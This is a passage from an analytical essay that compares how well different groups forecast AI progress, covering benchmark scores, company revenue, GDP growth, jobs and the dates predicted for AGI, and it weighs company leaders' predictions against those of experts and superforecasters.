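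Optimistic forecasts of benchmark results aren't always the most accurate, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey to be mostly good. The survey's respondents expected AI unusually soon, so their results are consistent with Todd's ranking, but they didn't underestimate progress on every question.

Revenue is stronger evidence for Todd's view, because it comes from customers rather than tests. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers considered aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If forecasters had been wrong only about benchmarks, their revenue forecasts should have been about right or too high.

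Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey of AI researchers about six years later and judged their forecasts for 32 milestones, taken together, to be "just right". Researchers' later forecasts may have underestimated the pace of AI progress for the same reason many of Todd's did: progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast.

This suggests a more basic problem with any ranking from the past 18 months. When a technology moves faster than nearly everyone expected, the most optimistic forecasters look the most accurate, whether or not they understand it better. On the tournament's climate questions, where technology advanced slowly, the more cautious superforecasters came closer. A group that is good at forecasting should do well in both situations, but none has yet shown that it can do this for AI.

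### Growth and jobs

The cautious forecasters have a better record on the wider economy. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there had been none as of October 2026.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Growing at 2.5% instead of 2.0% for 25 years would make the economy about 13% larger, which is substantial but hardly transformative.

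The employees' answer is very different from what their chief executives say in public. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Altman has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. People who treat the AI industry as one group of forecasters are usually thinking of a few executives.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid, using scenarios much like LEAP's. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%. Experts as a whole attributed about half of that decline to AI, equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs.

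Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. So forecasters who have predicted AI's abilities well may not predict its economic effects as well. Matthew Barnett, who wrote one of Metaculus' AGI questions, separates the two in a forecast on Taylor's list. He expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029, but doesn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then.

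The good record on GDP should also count for less because the forecasts that have held up were for the early years, when even many people who expect a transformation thought little would show in the statistics. Company leaders' warnings about jobs mostly concern years that haven't arrived.

### Whose AGI date to trust

The groups disagree much more about when AGI will arrive than about the next year or two. In 2025, according to Taylor's list, Altman said that AGI would probably arrive before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance within three years. Metaculus' latest median for general AI is November 2030. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050 and its superforecasters at 2047, if it arrives this century. Murphy and colleagues had noted earlier that the vast majority of the LEAP panel's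 forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders warn about.

Todd's rule uses company leaders' record to correct their dates, but nobody has tested it on predictions four years ahead. It implies that what leaders predict takes one to three times as long to happen as they say. Altman gave AGI up to about four years, so the rule would put it between 2029 and 2037. The rule comes from claims about the next few months, many of them about things that AI could already partly do, and it assumes that the event will happen at all.

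The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the AI Digest survey both tested whether forecasters' near-term accuracy was related to their long-range views, and found almost no link. Both tests were small, but they give little reason to prefer the AGI dates of the forecasters who best predicted benchmark scores.

The mathematics results don't settle the question either. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem about three years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but AI solved one first. The researchers misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI compared with other work, but this doesn't show how much they misjudged the other work. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof, while there is no similar check for running a school or managing a building site. One anonymous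 forecaster on Taylor's list predicted in 2025 that AI would dominate human mathematicians within five years without speeding up technology. The first part of that prediction looks on track so far, and it is compatible with a late date for AGI.

Still, the recent record should make people somewhat less confident in the AGI dates furthest in the future. Some researchers' forecasts about mathematics were nearly three decades too late, and AI has already passed the benchmark scores that some panelists forecast for 2030. Both groups based their AGI dates on much the same picture of AI progress. If that picture underestimated the speed of progress where it can be checked, it may well do so elsewhere. This is a reason to move the experts' dates somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show that the company leaders' dates are right.

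The leaders' forecasts will be the first to be tested. Musk's deadline for superintelligence is the end of 2026. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is impressive evidence for one discipline, mathematics, but graders will have to decide how many disciplines count as "most".
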